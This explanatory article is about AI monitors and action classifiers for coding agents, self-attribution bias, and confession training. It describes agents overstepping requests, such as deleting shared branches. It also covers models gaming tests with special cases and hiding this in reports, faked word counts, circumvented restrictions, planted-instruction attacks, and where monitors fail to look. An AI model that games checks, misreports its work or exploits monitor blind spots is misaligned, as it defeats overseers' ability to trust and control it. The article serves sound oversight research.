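The labels should come from something other than the model under test, such as software tests, a human reviewer or a record of what the action did. Otherwise the model's mistakes can disappear from the results. Suppose a model takes 100 dangerous actions as the agent, then labels 30 of them harmless. If the same model, acting as the monitor, misses those 30 and another 10, its true miss rate is 40%. The measured rate will be only 10 out of 70, or 14%, because the 30 mislabeled actions aren't counted as dangerous.

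Real examples of harm are hard to collect. Anthropic says it had only 52 because Claude must first attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone must then capture and label it. The examples came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or the action was flagged afterward, so the test leaves out harm that nobody noticed. With so few examples, the 17% miss rate is also imprecise, since nine misses out of 52 are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

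*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless examples to set a threshold with 95% confidence that false alarms stay below 5%. By the same arithmetic, a monitor would have to catch 59 out of 59 dangerous actions before a developer could be equally confident that it misses fewer than 5%. If an agent does something dangerous once in 5,000 actions (again an assumed figure), collecting 59 dangerous examples takes about 295,000 actions.

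Extreme misbehavior is rarer still. Wang and colleagues had trouble getting models to produce any, so they couldn't check how often a model wrongly disowns its own.

Developers can rerun situations in which an agent has already misbehaved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a model built for long tasks circumvented restrictions during internal use, in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built a new monitor and let the model act again in a small set of the original environments. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be of low severity. Rerunning these situations comes close to testing on fresh actions, but OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always repeat its misbehavior, so a rerun may not yield a usable example.

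Synthetic attacks are easier to produce in quantity. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted them into real coding sessions to test auto mode, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were deliberately more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. With planted code comments, like those in Khullar and colleagues' security test, the deployed model writes the dangerous patch itself. This method can supply many on-policy examples of an agent following an attacker's instructions, but none of an agent deleting the wrong folder while trying to help.

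## What makes a model rate its own action more favourably?

A model most likely rates its own action more favourably because the action both appears where the model's replies normally appear and looks like something the model would do. Telling a model that it wrote something has a much smaller effect. A preference for familiar text can't fully explain the bias, because the rating changes even when the text stays the same. Much of the evidence is indirect, since most experiments on possible causes measured whether models changed their answers or missed errors, not how they rated dangerous actions.

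### Does it matter if the prompt says who acted?

Telling a model that it wrote a code patch usually does little to produce the bias. Khullar and colleagues showed models the vulnerable patches from their security test in a new conversation and said that the rating model had written them, that another model had, or nothing about the author. For any given model, the average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Risk ratings fell much further when a model's own patch appeared in an assistant message.

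Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that such statements do have an effect. They had ten models choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 prewritten sentences about events, characters, settings and style. The models then scored these selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other criteria. A label described each selection as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model, and half of the labels were false. Because all the sentences came from the same list, the judges could not use writing style to tell whose selection they were scoring.

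Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher when they were labeled as the judge's own than when they were labeled as another model's. Who had actually made the selection hardly mattered, as judges gave selections labeled as their own an average of 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false. Compared with their unlabeled scores, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 0.443 points more to selections labeled as its own and Claude Opus 4.7 gave 0.275 more, but neither reliably marked down selections labeled as another model's. GPT-5.5 instead scored selections labeled as another model's 0.34 points lower and those labeled as its own about the same.

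In *Structured but Fragile*, four models rated plans for defending a computer network on a six-step scale from "very bad" to "excellent". The researchers swapped the names on the plans, so that Claude, for example, rated ChatGPT's plan under the name Claude. The average shift in ratings was zero, but there were small shifts in both directions, from +0.33 for ChatGPT to −0.26 for Gemini.

| Study | What the models rated | Label | Average shift | Share of the scale |
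|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | Vulnerable code patches | Own, another model's or none | Usually within 0.5 | Up to about 5% |
| Chae and colleagues | Story ingredients | "Your own" or another model's | 0.43 | 7% |
| Chae and colleagues | Research proposals, overall score | "Your own" or another model's | 0.20 | 2% |
| *Structured but Fragile* | Network defense plans | The rating model's name or none | 0.0 | 0% |

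The shifts in the first two studies are similar in size, even though the studies seem to contradict each other. Both shifts are much smaller than the drop for phishing clicks, which was about 20% of the scale.

The remaining differences probably depend on what else the judge can base its rating on. There is no correct set of story ingredients, so a judge has little besides its own taste and the label. In a code patch with a security hole, there is a specific flaw to find. For the defense plans, the judge had to rate how far each plan reduced the attacker's best chance of success. Another test in *Structured but Fragile* supports this explanation. The researchers labeled a deliberately poor plan "optimal defender" and counted how often it outscored the plan that really was optimal. The poor plan won in 26% of cases when the prompt specified risk reduction, in 43% when the criteria were vaguer,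 and in 71% when the models also gave numerical scores instead of verbal grades.

The wording of the label may also matter. "Your own selection" marks the action as the evaluator's own for any model, but the name Claude does so only for a model that identifies itself as Claude. The prompt did ask each evaluator to report its model name, so this difference is at best part of the explanation.

A label's effect can also vary with the criterion being scored. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test on research proposals, the "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points out of ten but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A developer therefore can't infer from higher quality scores that the same label would lower a risk rating.

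*Who Flips?* (2026) found that models were more likely to abandon an answer when told that they had written the argument against it. Seven models answered questions and then read an argument for a different answer. When the prompt said that the model itself had produced the argument in an earlier session, the models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average than when the same argument was anonymous. The effect appeared in all seven models, though it was only half a point for Llama-3.1-8B. Stated authorship seems to make text somewhat more credible to a model, but not enough to explain the large shifts in the follow-up format.

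### Do models simply like text that sounds like them?

Before researchers studied self-attribution, they had noticed that models used as judges often prefer their own outputs. Chae and colleagues describe the two main explanations, both from 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognizing their own text also preferred it more strongly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri attributed the preference to familiarity. They found that judges favor text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict, and a model's own output tends to be easy for it to predict.

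These are explanations of self-preference bias, in which a judge compares different texts. This bias may be smaller than it looks, because a model can prefer its own work when that work is better. In the unlabeled part of the story test, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections highly. Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points below the others. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, judges favoured their own selections by an average of 0.003 points.

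Recognition and familiarity can't by themselves explain why a model rates the same text differently in a new conversation than in a follow-up, because something has to differ between the two conversations to change the rating. If a model adds one point to any patch written in its own style, a patch that deserves a 5 gets a 6 in both formats. Knowledge gaps can't explain the difference either, since a model that doesn't know that a certain database query is unsafe will overlook the problem in both.

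However, familiarity could differ between them, since G. and Lindsey found that a model predicts its own text most confidently when it appears in an assistant message. A patch might therefore seem more familiar in the follow-up, which might raise its rating. This version of the familiarity explanation fits the evidence, but nobody seems to have tested whether ratings become more lenient as the text becomes more predictable.

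Recognition could also strengthen an effect that begins with position. In the code tests, the shift appeared mainly when a model rated its own patches. Another model's patch in the same place mostly didn't get a similar boost, which suggests that position isn't enough, although the researchers may have told the rating model that the patch came from elsewhere. Phishing clicks got more lenient ratings even though the researchers had supplied them. Perhaps a model is lenient by default towards anything in the assistant slot, and signs of another author, which are scarce in a click, weaken the effect.

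### Does an earlier answer bind the model?

Position could matter because an assistant message works like a commitment. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to pick a city's correct latitude from two options. In a second prompt, they gave Gemma advice attributed to another, made-up model and let it choose again. Gemma's first answer was still visible in the conversation half the time, and was replaced with "xx" the other half.

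Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its original answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. Without any advice, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing the answer also raised the probability Gemma assigned to it by 0.21. This extra confidence was unjustified because the visible answer added no new information about the city. With the answer hidden and no advice given, Gemma's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated.

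Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was simply copying its earlier answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible. It evidently still processed the question and didn't just keep whatever answer appeared in the assistant slot. They also report that the effect of seeing the answer disappeared when they attributed it to another model. This supports authorship as the explanation, since the mere presence of an answer would have the same effect no matter whose it was.

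Whether a model agrees with the content also matters, according to *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). Suppose a model answers a moral question with "yes" in 80% of new conversations and "no" in the rest. If it ignored its earlier reply, it would change a "no" to a "yes" 80% of the time. The models in this study changed their moral answers much less often than such a baseline predicts, so their earlier replies did make them less likely to switch. This effect was weaker for answers they rarely gave. After a follow-up remark expressing fair confidence, nine of ten models dropped their rare answers at rates 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points higher than their usual ones. The models had generated these rare answers themselves, so having written an answer isn't enough to make a model keep it.

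This suggests that ratings in the code tests might shift more for a model's own patches because the model agrees with their content, not because it recognizes itself as the author. A model's own patch usually reflects choices it would make again, which is less often true of another model's patch. Agreement should also raise the rating in a new conversation, so it could produce the bias only in combination with the patch's position in the conversation.

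In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) looked inside 22 open models for the source of such effects. Each model received a question such as "Is chess a sport?", an inserted answer in an assistant message, and a second question about chess. The two versions of each conversation differed only in whether the inserted answer was "Yes" or "No". In all but one of the models, this difference changed the probability of a "yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average.

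Armstrong traced most of this effect to a single direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Canceling that direction left at most 17% of the effect. But the second answer often moved away from the first. In one small Qwen model, the two answers moved together in 12% of pairs when the system message presented the model as a survey respondent, and in 81% when it presented the model as a helpful assistant. Opposite answers aren't always inconsistent, since someone who considers chess a sport may deny that it is mainly a hobby. Still, a simple tendency to repeat earlier answers would not predict that the second answer would move away from the first.

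Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to behave like coherent agents may distort their ratings. Armstrong's results give this idea little support. Armstrong compared three pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. In all three pairs, the answers moved together less often after tuning, and in Mistral 7B the share fell from 93% to 48%. But yes-or-no questions about chess are far removed from training on long agent tasks, and Armstrong compared "yes" with "no", not a model's own answer with someone else's.

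### Why do models miss errors in their own replies?

The closest parallel to self-attribution bias is the self-correction blind spot that Tsui measured, in which models miss errors in their own replies that they would correct in a user's message. Tsui inserted the errors, so the effect of placing an error in the model's reply rather than the user's message didn't depend on the model recognizing its own work.

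Tsui's explanation is that models trained on few examples of a writer noticing and correcting a mistake rarely produce the words that begin a correction. Adding one such word to the model's reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. So the models could fix many of these errors but didn't start doing so unprompted.

This explanation fits the same-turn format best, because there the model writes its rating as a continuation of the text that contains the action. It fits the previous-turn format less well, because the model does not have to start the correction itself when a user interrupts to ask "How risky was that click?" If missing correction words were the whole problem, that question should remove much of the bias, but the ratings of clicks and insecure code were still too lenient.

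Song expected the blind spot to extend to reviews, because a review in the same conversation presents the work as the model's own. But Song didn't measure the blind spot directly, and a single review worked about as well in the same conversation as in a different one. A model's failure to interrupt itself may be a separate problem from its leniency in a later review.

### Could it be the surrounding conversation?

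One commenter on the 2026 study wondered whether the bias arises because the content appears in the conversation twice, or because the model can still see what led up to it. For code correctness, the published prompts rule out repetition, because the patch appears only once whether the model rates it in a new conversation or in a follow-up, which refers only to "the above patch".

The context leading up to an action is harder to rule out as a cause of the bias. The model's hidden reasoning can't be essential, because Khullar and colleagues removed it from the conversation and the bias remained. But an agent's session also contains instructions, earlier steps and whatever persuaded it to act. If an email agent forwards a confidential document because an earlier message made this seem necessary, the same message can make the leak seem reasonable when the agent rates it. In the security test,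 a planted comment might influence the rating as well as the patch if the model can still see it.

The comparisons between models count against the simple explanation that the follow-up format or its surroundings make any patch look better. If that were the cause, ratings of other models' patches should have risen about as much as ratings of the model's own. For the same reason, the difference can't come just from a baseline prompt that is harsher in general. The multiple-choice tests also count against general anchoring, because ratings rose more for the option a model had chosen than for the alternatives.

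### Is this the same as human commitment bias?

Khullar and colleagues compare their finding to two human tendencies. Commitment bias leads people to put more resources into a failing project because they started it. Choice-supportive bias leads them to remember the option they chose more favourably than the ones they rejected. Models learn from text in which people defend their decisions, so they may well have learned the pattern there, but none of these experiments tests where it came from.

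Gemma's behaviour only partly resembles human bias. It stuck to its visible answers, as a person might, but it also overreacted to advice that contradicted it, which a person with a strong confirmation bias would discount. When its first answer was hidden and the advice opposed that answer, Gemma's confidence changed 2.58 times as much as the stated reliability of the advice justified. When the answer was visible, the change was still about twice as large as justified, after the researchers corrected for the boost from seeing the answer. Gemma gave roughly the right weight to advice that agreed with it.

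People usually remember making a decision, but a model may not, which is useful to developers. Kumaran and colleagues could remove Gemma's commitment to its choice by replacing one letter with "xx", because the model had no other record of that choice.

### Which causes remain possible?

The data rule out repetition of the patch and a generally harsher baseline prompt as explanations for the code results. A fixed preference for the model's own style or a lack of security knowledge could not fully explain them either, since both would affect the two formats equally. Telling the model who wrote the work can shift its ratings, especially when the criteria are vague, but the shifts are too small for this to be the main cause.

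The remaining effect comes from position and depends on the content. The patch may resemble the model's own writing, match what the model would do again, or become more predictable in the assistant slot, and existing tests can't separate these possibilities. In long sessions, the events leading up to an action could add to the effect. The phishing results could also reflect an effect of timing unrelated to authorship. None of these explanations involves deliberate collusion, in which copies of a model cover for one another, but an average bias toward leniency can let through the same dangerous actions.

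## How should a classifier that approves an agent's actions be built?

A developer should run the classifier in a separate model call and show it a prepared record of what the user asked for and what the agent did. Asking the agent itself in a follow-up question is cheaper, but models often judge an action more leniently when asked that way. Anthropic and OpenAI both use separate calls for their coding agents, though they disagree about what the classifier should read. Their published figures don't show how much the separation helps, and a separate classifier can still judge poorly.

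### A follow-up question or a separate call?

Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its coding agent went too far. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

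The classifier can be a follow-up question that the software adds to the end of the agent's own conversation, asking whether the command should run. Answering takes little compute, and the model has a lot of context about the case, including which branches the agent found and what the user said about them.

The proposed command now appears to be the model's own, which can make its verdict more lenient. The conversation also contains whatever led the agent to propose the deletion, such as its own argument that nobody needs the branches. If a file or web page misled the agent, that text is still there when the model judges the command.

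In a separate call, the software sends a record of the case to a model whose only job is to judge it. This avoids the problem of self-grading only if the record is presented as material to be judged. The problem returns if a developer opens a new conversation but pastes in the agent's steps as the classifier's own replies.

A separate call to the classifier uses more computation than a follow-up question in the agent's session. Suppose the session is 100,000 tokens long and the record for the classifier takes up 10,000. A follow-up question might add 50 new tokens and reuse the stored results for the rest, while the separate call may have to process all 10,000. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, each check sends part of the transcript and delays the action by a round trip. On Enterprise plans and accounts that pay for the Claude API, these checks count toward the customer's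 token usage. When it launched the feature, Anthropic expected only a small effect on cost and delay.

Self-attribution is one reason to use a separate call, though it may have little effect for some models and tasks. A separate call also lets the developer decide what the classifier reads, which isn't possible when the question comes at the end of the agent's full conversation.

### Which actions does auto mode check?

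Claude Code's auto mode sends only some of the agent's actions to a classifier. Anthropic describes three tiers.

Fixed rules come first, and the actions they allow skip the classifier. Claude Code always allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching for text, and users can add rules for commands they trust. When auto mode starts, the software sets aside user rules broad enough to permit almost any command, because the classifier would otherwise never see the most dangerous ones. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, stay in force.

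The second tier covers edits to files inside the project folder, which don't need a model's approval. The user can inspect and undo these edits through version control, software that keeps a history of changes.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It assesses what a command would do, so a harmless-looking wrapper around a destructive script shouldn't change the verdict. It also treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user approves it. The request to clean up branches therefore doesn't authorize a mass deletion on the server.

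These tiers keep costs down, but auto mode then doesn't check the kind of action with the strongest evidence of self-attribution bias. In their coding tests, Khullar and colleagues had models rate patches, which are usually edits inside the project. If the agent writes a database query that an attacker could manipulate, the classifier doesn't review the edit when the agent makes it.

Some actions are too dangerous to leave to a classifier's judgment alone. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier by default no longer reviewed recognized commands to delete the user's home directory or the entire file system, and no user rule could approve them. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve leaks of code or secrets. A user who wants to make such a transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

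### What should the classifier read?

In the branch example, auto mode's classifier reads the user's request and the delete command. It doesn't read the agent's explanation of why the branches are safe to delete, or the list the server returned. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes tool results because they are the main way an attacker's instructions could reach the classifier. A separate filter scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

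Anthropic also tried a classifier that could read the prose and the tool results, but it did worse on the company's test set of overeager actions, in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user wanted. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic settled on a classifier that reads user messages and tool calls.

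Self-attribution bias might not be the reason a Claude model became a worse judge when it could read another Claude model's prose. The agent's arguments might have persuaded any reader, including a model from another company. The longer transcript might also have made the important command harder to notice, which is part of Anthropic's own explanation. The test added the prose and the tool results together, so it's unclear which of them made the classifier less accurate. To separate persuasion from self-attribution, Anthropic could give the same prose to classifiers from different model families, or keep the arguments and change the style. Whichever explanation is correct, the practical conclusion is to leave the prose out.

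Leaving out the tool results can deprive the classifier of information it needs. In another incident from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the closest name. The classifier sees a command that names a particular job, but it can't tell whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because leaving out the results gives better protection against planted instructions. The current rules handle one version of the problem by blocking certain deletions when the record doesn't show what they would delete. The agent can then try again with the exact path written out.

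Giving the classifier more information can help if the agent didn't write it. Anthropic now has Claude Code itself check for unsaved work before running a command that could destroy it, and pass the result to the classifier. The classifier also reads the project's file of standing instructions for Claude. After Apollo Research's attacks exposed weaknesses, Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context about the environment, such as whether a repository is public or private. In a retest on attacks that Anthropic had not seen, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

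The labels in a record can mislead a classifier too. When an agent delegates work to a second agent, called a subagent, the first agent's instructions appear in the subagent's conversation as a user message. A classifier that looked only at that conversation would treat the task as authorized by a person. Auto mode therefore reviews the instructions before the subagent starts, while they can still be identified as coming from an agent. It also reviews the subagent's work at the end.

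### Why does auto mode decide twice?

The classifier first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, and Anthropic tells it to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the same model gets the same record with an instruction to reason carefully. Only the last instruction differs, so the second check can reuse nearly all of the first one's stored computation. A separate call can therefore save some of the computation that a follow-up question would save.

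Anthropic published these error rates for the version it launched:

| Stage | Harmless real actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first check alone would block 850 and the full system only 40. But the second check also releases dangerous actions. On the real cases, the full system's miss rate is 10.4 percentage points higher than the first check's, so about 60% of the full system's misses are actions that the first check had flagged. For the synthetic leaks, the share is about 68%.

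Both miss rates in the middle column are imprecise because they come from only 52 real cases. The 6.6% rate doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged whether the user had consented to the action, not how dangerous it was. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording that was better overall. Self-attribution probably doesn't explain these errors, because a classifier that favored the action as its own should also have underestimated the danger.

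A developer with more to lose could block actions based on the first check alone. If an agent sent the classifier 100 harmless actions a day, this would block eight or nine of them, compared with one every two or three days under the full system. That might be reasonable for a hospital's production database, but most programmers would probably turn the classifier off.

False alarms do less harm when the agent can recover from them. Auto mode returns a refusal to the agent and tells it to find a safer route, so a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user, because the classifier could make a mistake on each new attempt. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code refuses an action if Anthropic's server was supposed to review it but returned no verdict.

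### Is the classifier a different model from the agent?

At launch, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default, whichever model the user chooses as the agent. The error rates in the table are therefore for an older model with older rules.

The agent and the classifier can still be the same model. The classifier runs on Sonnet 5 by default, so the two match when a user picks Sonnet 5 as the agent. They also match if Sonnet 5 isn't available and the classifier falls back on the session's own model, as it usually does. In most other sessions, one Claude model judges another, though a user can choose a different model for the classifier.

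How much this matters is uncertain, since a model's leniency toward its own work only sometimes extends to other models' work. Using a new conversation that leaves out the agent's prose should remove much of that leniency, but it can't fix gaps in knowledge that related models share. For example, if neither Opus 5 nor Sonnet 5 can identify a certain command as one that erases backups, the classifier will approve it however it is presented.

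In a newer arrangement, Anthropic's server reviews actions as part of the session's own model requests, without separate classifier calls. However, the documentation describes the stripped-down record only for requests that Claude Code itself sends, so it is unclear whether the server's check is equally separate from the agent's conversation. If the check shares that conversation, it could bring back the risks of a follow-up question, and the launch figures wouldn't show whether it had.

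### Does auto mode catch more than people do?

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands, while people caught 13.6%. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but never ran the command.

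The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used this test to justify making auto mode the default. The testers may have been less careful than programmers at work because none of their own code was at stake, though knowing they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect.

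The planted commands may have been easy for a classifier to catch. The software swapped them into an ordinary request, so many probably had little to do with what the tester had asked for, and auto mode checks for that mismatch. Real overeager actions look more like the user's request. The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, auto mode let through 116 commands that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous.

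Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The grading model could also have made errors.

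Together, these results are good evidence that auto mode is safer than the habitual clicking it replaces. They provide much less evidence about how it compares with a person who reads each command, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The results also don't show which part of the design makes auto mode safer, because Anthropic didn't compare it with a follow-up question in either case.

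### How does OpenAI review Codex's requests?

OpenAI relies more on the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and is usually confined to the current workspace. Most actions stay within these limits and need no review. When Codex needs to go beyond them, Auto-review can send the request to its reviewer instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox and asked to leave it for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 requests and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

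At launch, OpenAI's reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to low reasoning. Unlike auto mode's classifier, it can read the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs, which are the kinds of text that made Anthropic's classifier worse. According to OpenAI, it doesn't get the agent's hidden reasoning, but it can occasionally run its own read-only checks. It could therefore look up which branches a delete command would remove. No published test compares the two designs on the same cases, so each company may be right about its own model.

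Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to steal secrets, upload data or run an attacker's code. Its refusal rate for attacks falls to 90.2% when other kinds, such as destructive deletions, are included, though the researchers consider most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Some of its refusals of the other 0.9% may be correct, since users approve nearly everything.

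These numbers don't show that Codex's reviewer is better than Anthropic's, because the 90.3% comes from synthetic cases and Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from real ones. Both systems also have to decide what the user has agreed to. OpenAI lets its reviewer approve even high-risk actions if the user has sufficiently authorized them, and Anthropic's classifier made most of its mistakes on questions of consent.

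Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to compare Claude's auto mode with Codex's Auto-review, using 72 scenarios with planted instructions, each run ten times. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But attacks on recent Claude models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the difference comes from the agents' own resistance to such attacks, not from the classifiers. Within Codex, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and no reviewer, so Auto-review did appear to help considerably.

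Trębacz and colleagues report that their own testers found cases in which the reviewer could be misled. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model might make a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

### Can another model tell good work from bad?

A different reviewer may still judge poorly. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten recent models as code reviewers. On average, the models judged correctly 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

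The code came from agents working through series of requests based on the histories of real software projects. Hidden tests, most of them written by the projects' developers, determined whether each implementation was correct. Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations from each model and paired each with a correct one from the same model for the same request. All ten models then reviewed the 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written each one.

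Seven of the reviewers, including all four Claude models, were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. Youden's J, which is the share of wrong work rejected plus the share of correct work accepted, minus 1, was at most 0.15 for every model. This means even the best reviewer can't have been right more than about 57.5% of the time.

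In this experiment, switching from a Claude reviewer to an OpenAI one to avoid having Claude judge Claude would mostly have replaced missed errors with false alarms. The effect would have been much like lowering the threshold for flagging code, with little gain in the ability to tell good code from bad.

The task was harder than ordinary code review. The agents had submitted all of this work as finished, usually after it passed their own tests, so the obvious errors were probably already gone. The reviewers also had limited information. OpenAI reports that its code reviewer got better at finding real problems, and raised fewer false alarms, when it could search the whole repository and run the code. Because all the reviews were blind, the experiment doesn't measure what happens when a model believes the work is its own.

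Approving an action also differs from judging whether code works. A command that deletes branches on a shared server is visibly risky, so the classifier mainly has to decide whether the user asked for it. Auto mode's results suggest that models are much better at this than at finding subtle bugs. But some actions are dangerous only because of the code they release. A classifier may correctly conclude that the user asked to release a new version without detecting that the version will corrupt customer records.

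In the study by Cuadron and Gupta, outside evidence worked better than another model's opinion. When agents learned that a request had failed, but not what was wrong, and got one chance to repair it, the share of 20-request series they completed rose from 51% to 59% on average. For the two models tested with repeated messages, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of bare rejections. With repairs, agents also broke working features in more of the series. False alarms were less of a problem, since wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten reduced completion by at most two percentage points.

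For code, a developer needs tests that the agent can't rewrite and a person to review the changes that matter most. Anthropic's auto mode already enforces part of this. By default, its classifier blocks the agent from approving its own pull request, merging one that no human has approved, or turning off the project's automatic tests.

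## Can a model be trained to report truthfully on itself?

Training can make a model's reports on its own conduct more accurate if an outside judge scores the reports and admitting a violation doesn't reduce the model's reward. A model rewarded according to its own grades learns to give itself high ones. Even after good training, a self-report is still the model's answer to a follow-up question about its own work, and models tend to be lenient in that format. Self-reports can therefore supplement an outside check but not replace it.

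### What might a model know that an outside reader can't see?

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent adds a special case that returns the expected number only for that test. Someone reading the code may mistake the special case for a real requirement. The agent's hidden reasoning may show why the agent added it, which steps the agent skipped, and which guesses it was unsure about.

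*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) suggests that models often have this kind of knowledge but leave it out of their reports. In the 467 episodes studied, agents running on five different models cheated when a test conflicted with the written specification. Two judges agreed that the agent recognized the conflict in its reasoning in 97% of the episodes. In 35%, the agent considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. But the judges found that only 259 of the reports to the user (55%) disclosed the conflict even partly, and many of those used neutral terms such as "compatibility value" for the special case. A keyword search flagged 95 reports.

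The judges learned what the agents knew by reading the agents' reasoning, so this knowledge was hidden only from someone who saw just the code and the report. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger argument that doesn't depend on written reasoning. Unlike another model reading the transcript, a model reporting on its own answer has the weights (the numbers learned in training) that produced the answer, and can draw on the activations from that time, which may include reasoning it never put into words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites introspection experiments in which models had privileged access to information about themselves.

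Nobody seems to have measured how much this access improves a self-report. Barak and colleagues say they would like to compare a model's reports on its own transcripts with its reports on another model's. The access also depends on what remains in the conversation. If a developer copies only the action into a new conversation to avoid self-attribution bias, the model also loses most of its private knowledge.

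### How do confessions work?

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report their own violations. The model first answers the user, and training rewards the answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. A system message then asks for a confession, OpenAI's term for a report on that answer. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

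A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. What the model confesses does not affect the reward for its answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. A grader that is bad at counting might accept the labels as correct. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the word counts.

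Under OpenAI's method, the model keeps its reward for the letter even if it admits the trick, and it can earn more by admitting it. If it lost the letter's reward by confessing, training would favor hiding the trick. Barak and colleagues compare the method to an anonymous tip line where culprits can turn themselves in, collect the reward and keep the proceeds.

Removing the penalty isn't enough, because the model could also try to fool the judge of the confession. Barak and colleagues argue that confessing honestly is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Training will favor the trick. A lie in the confession might also work half the time, but an honest model can point to the line where it cheated, and the judge has only that claim to check. If the judge accepts such admissions more than half the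 time, an honest confession earns more reward on average than a lie.

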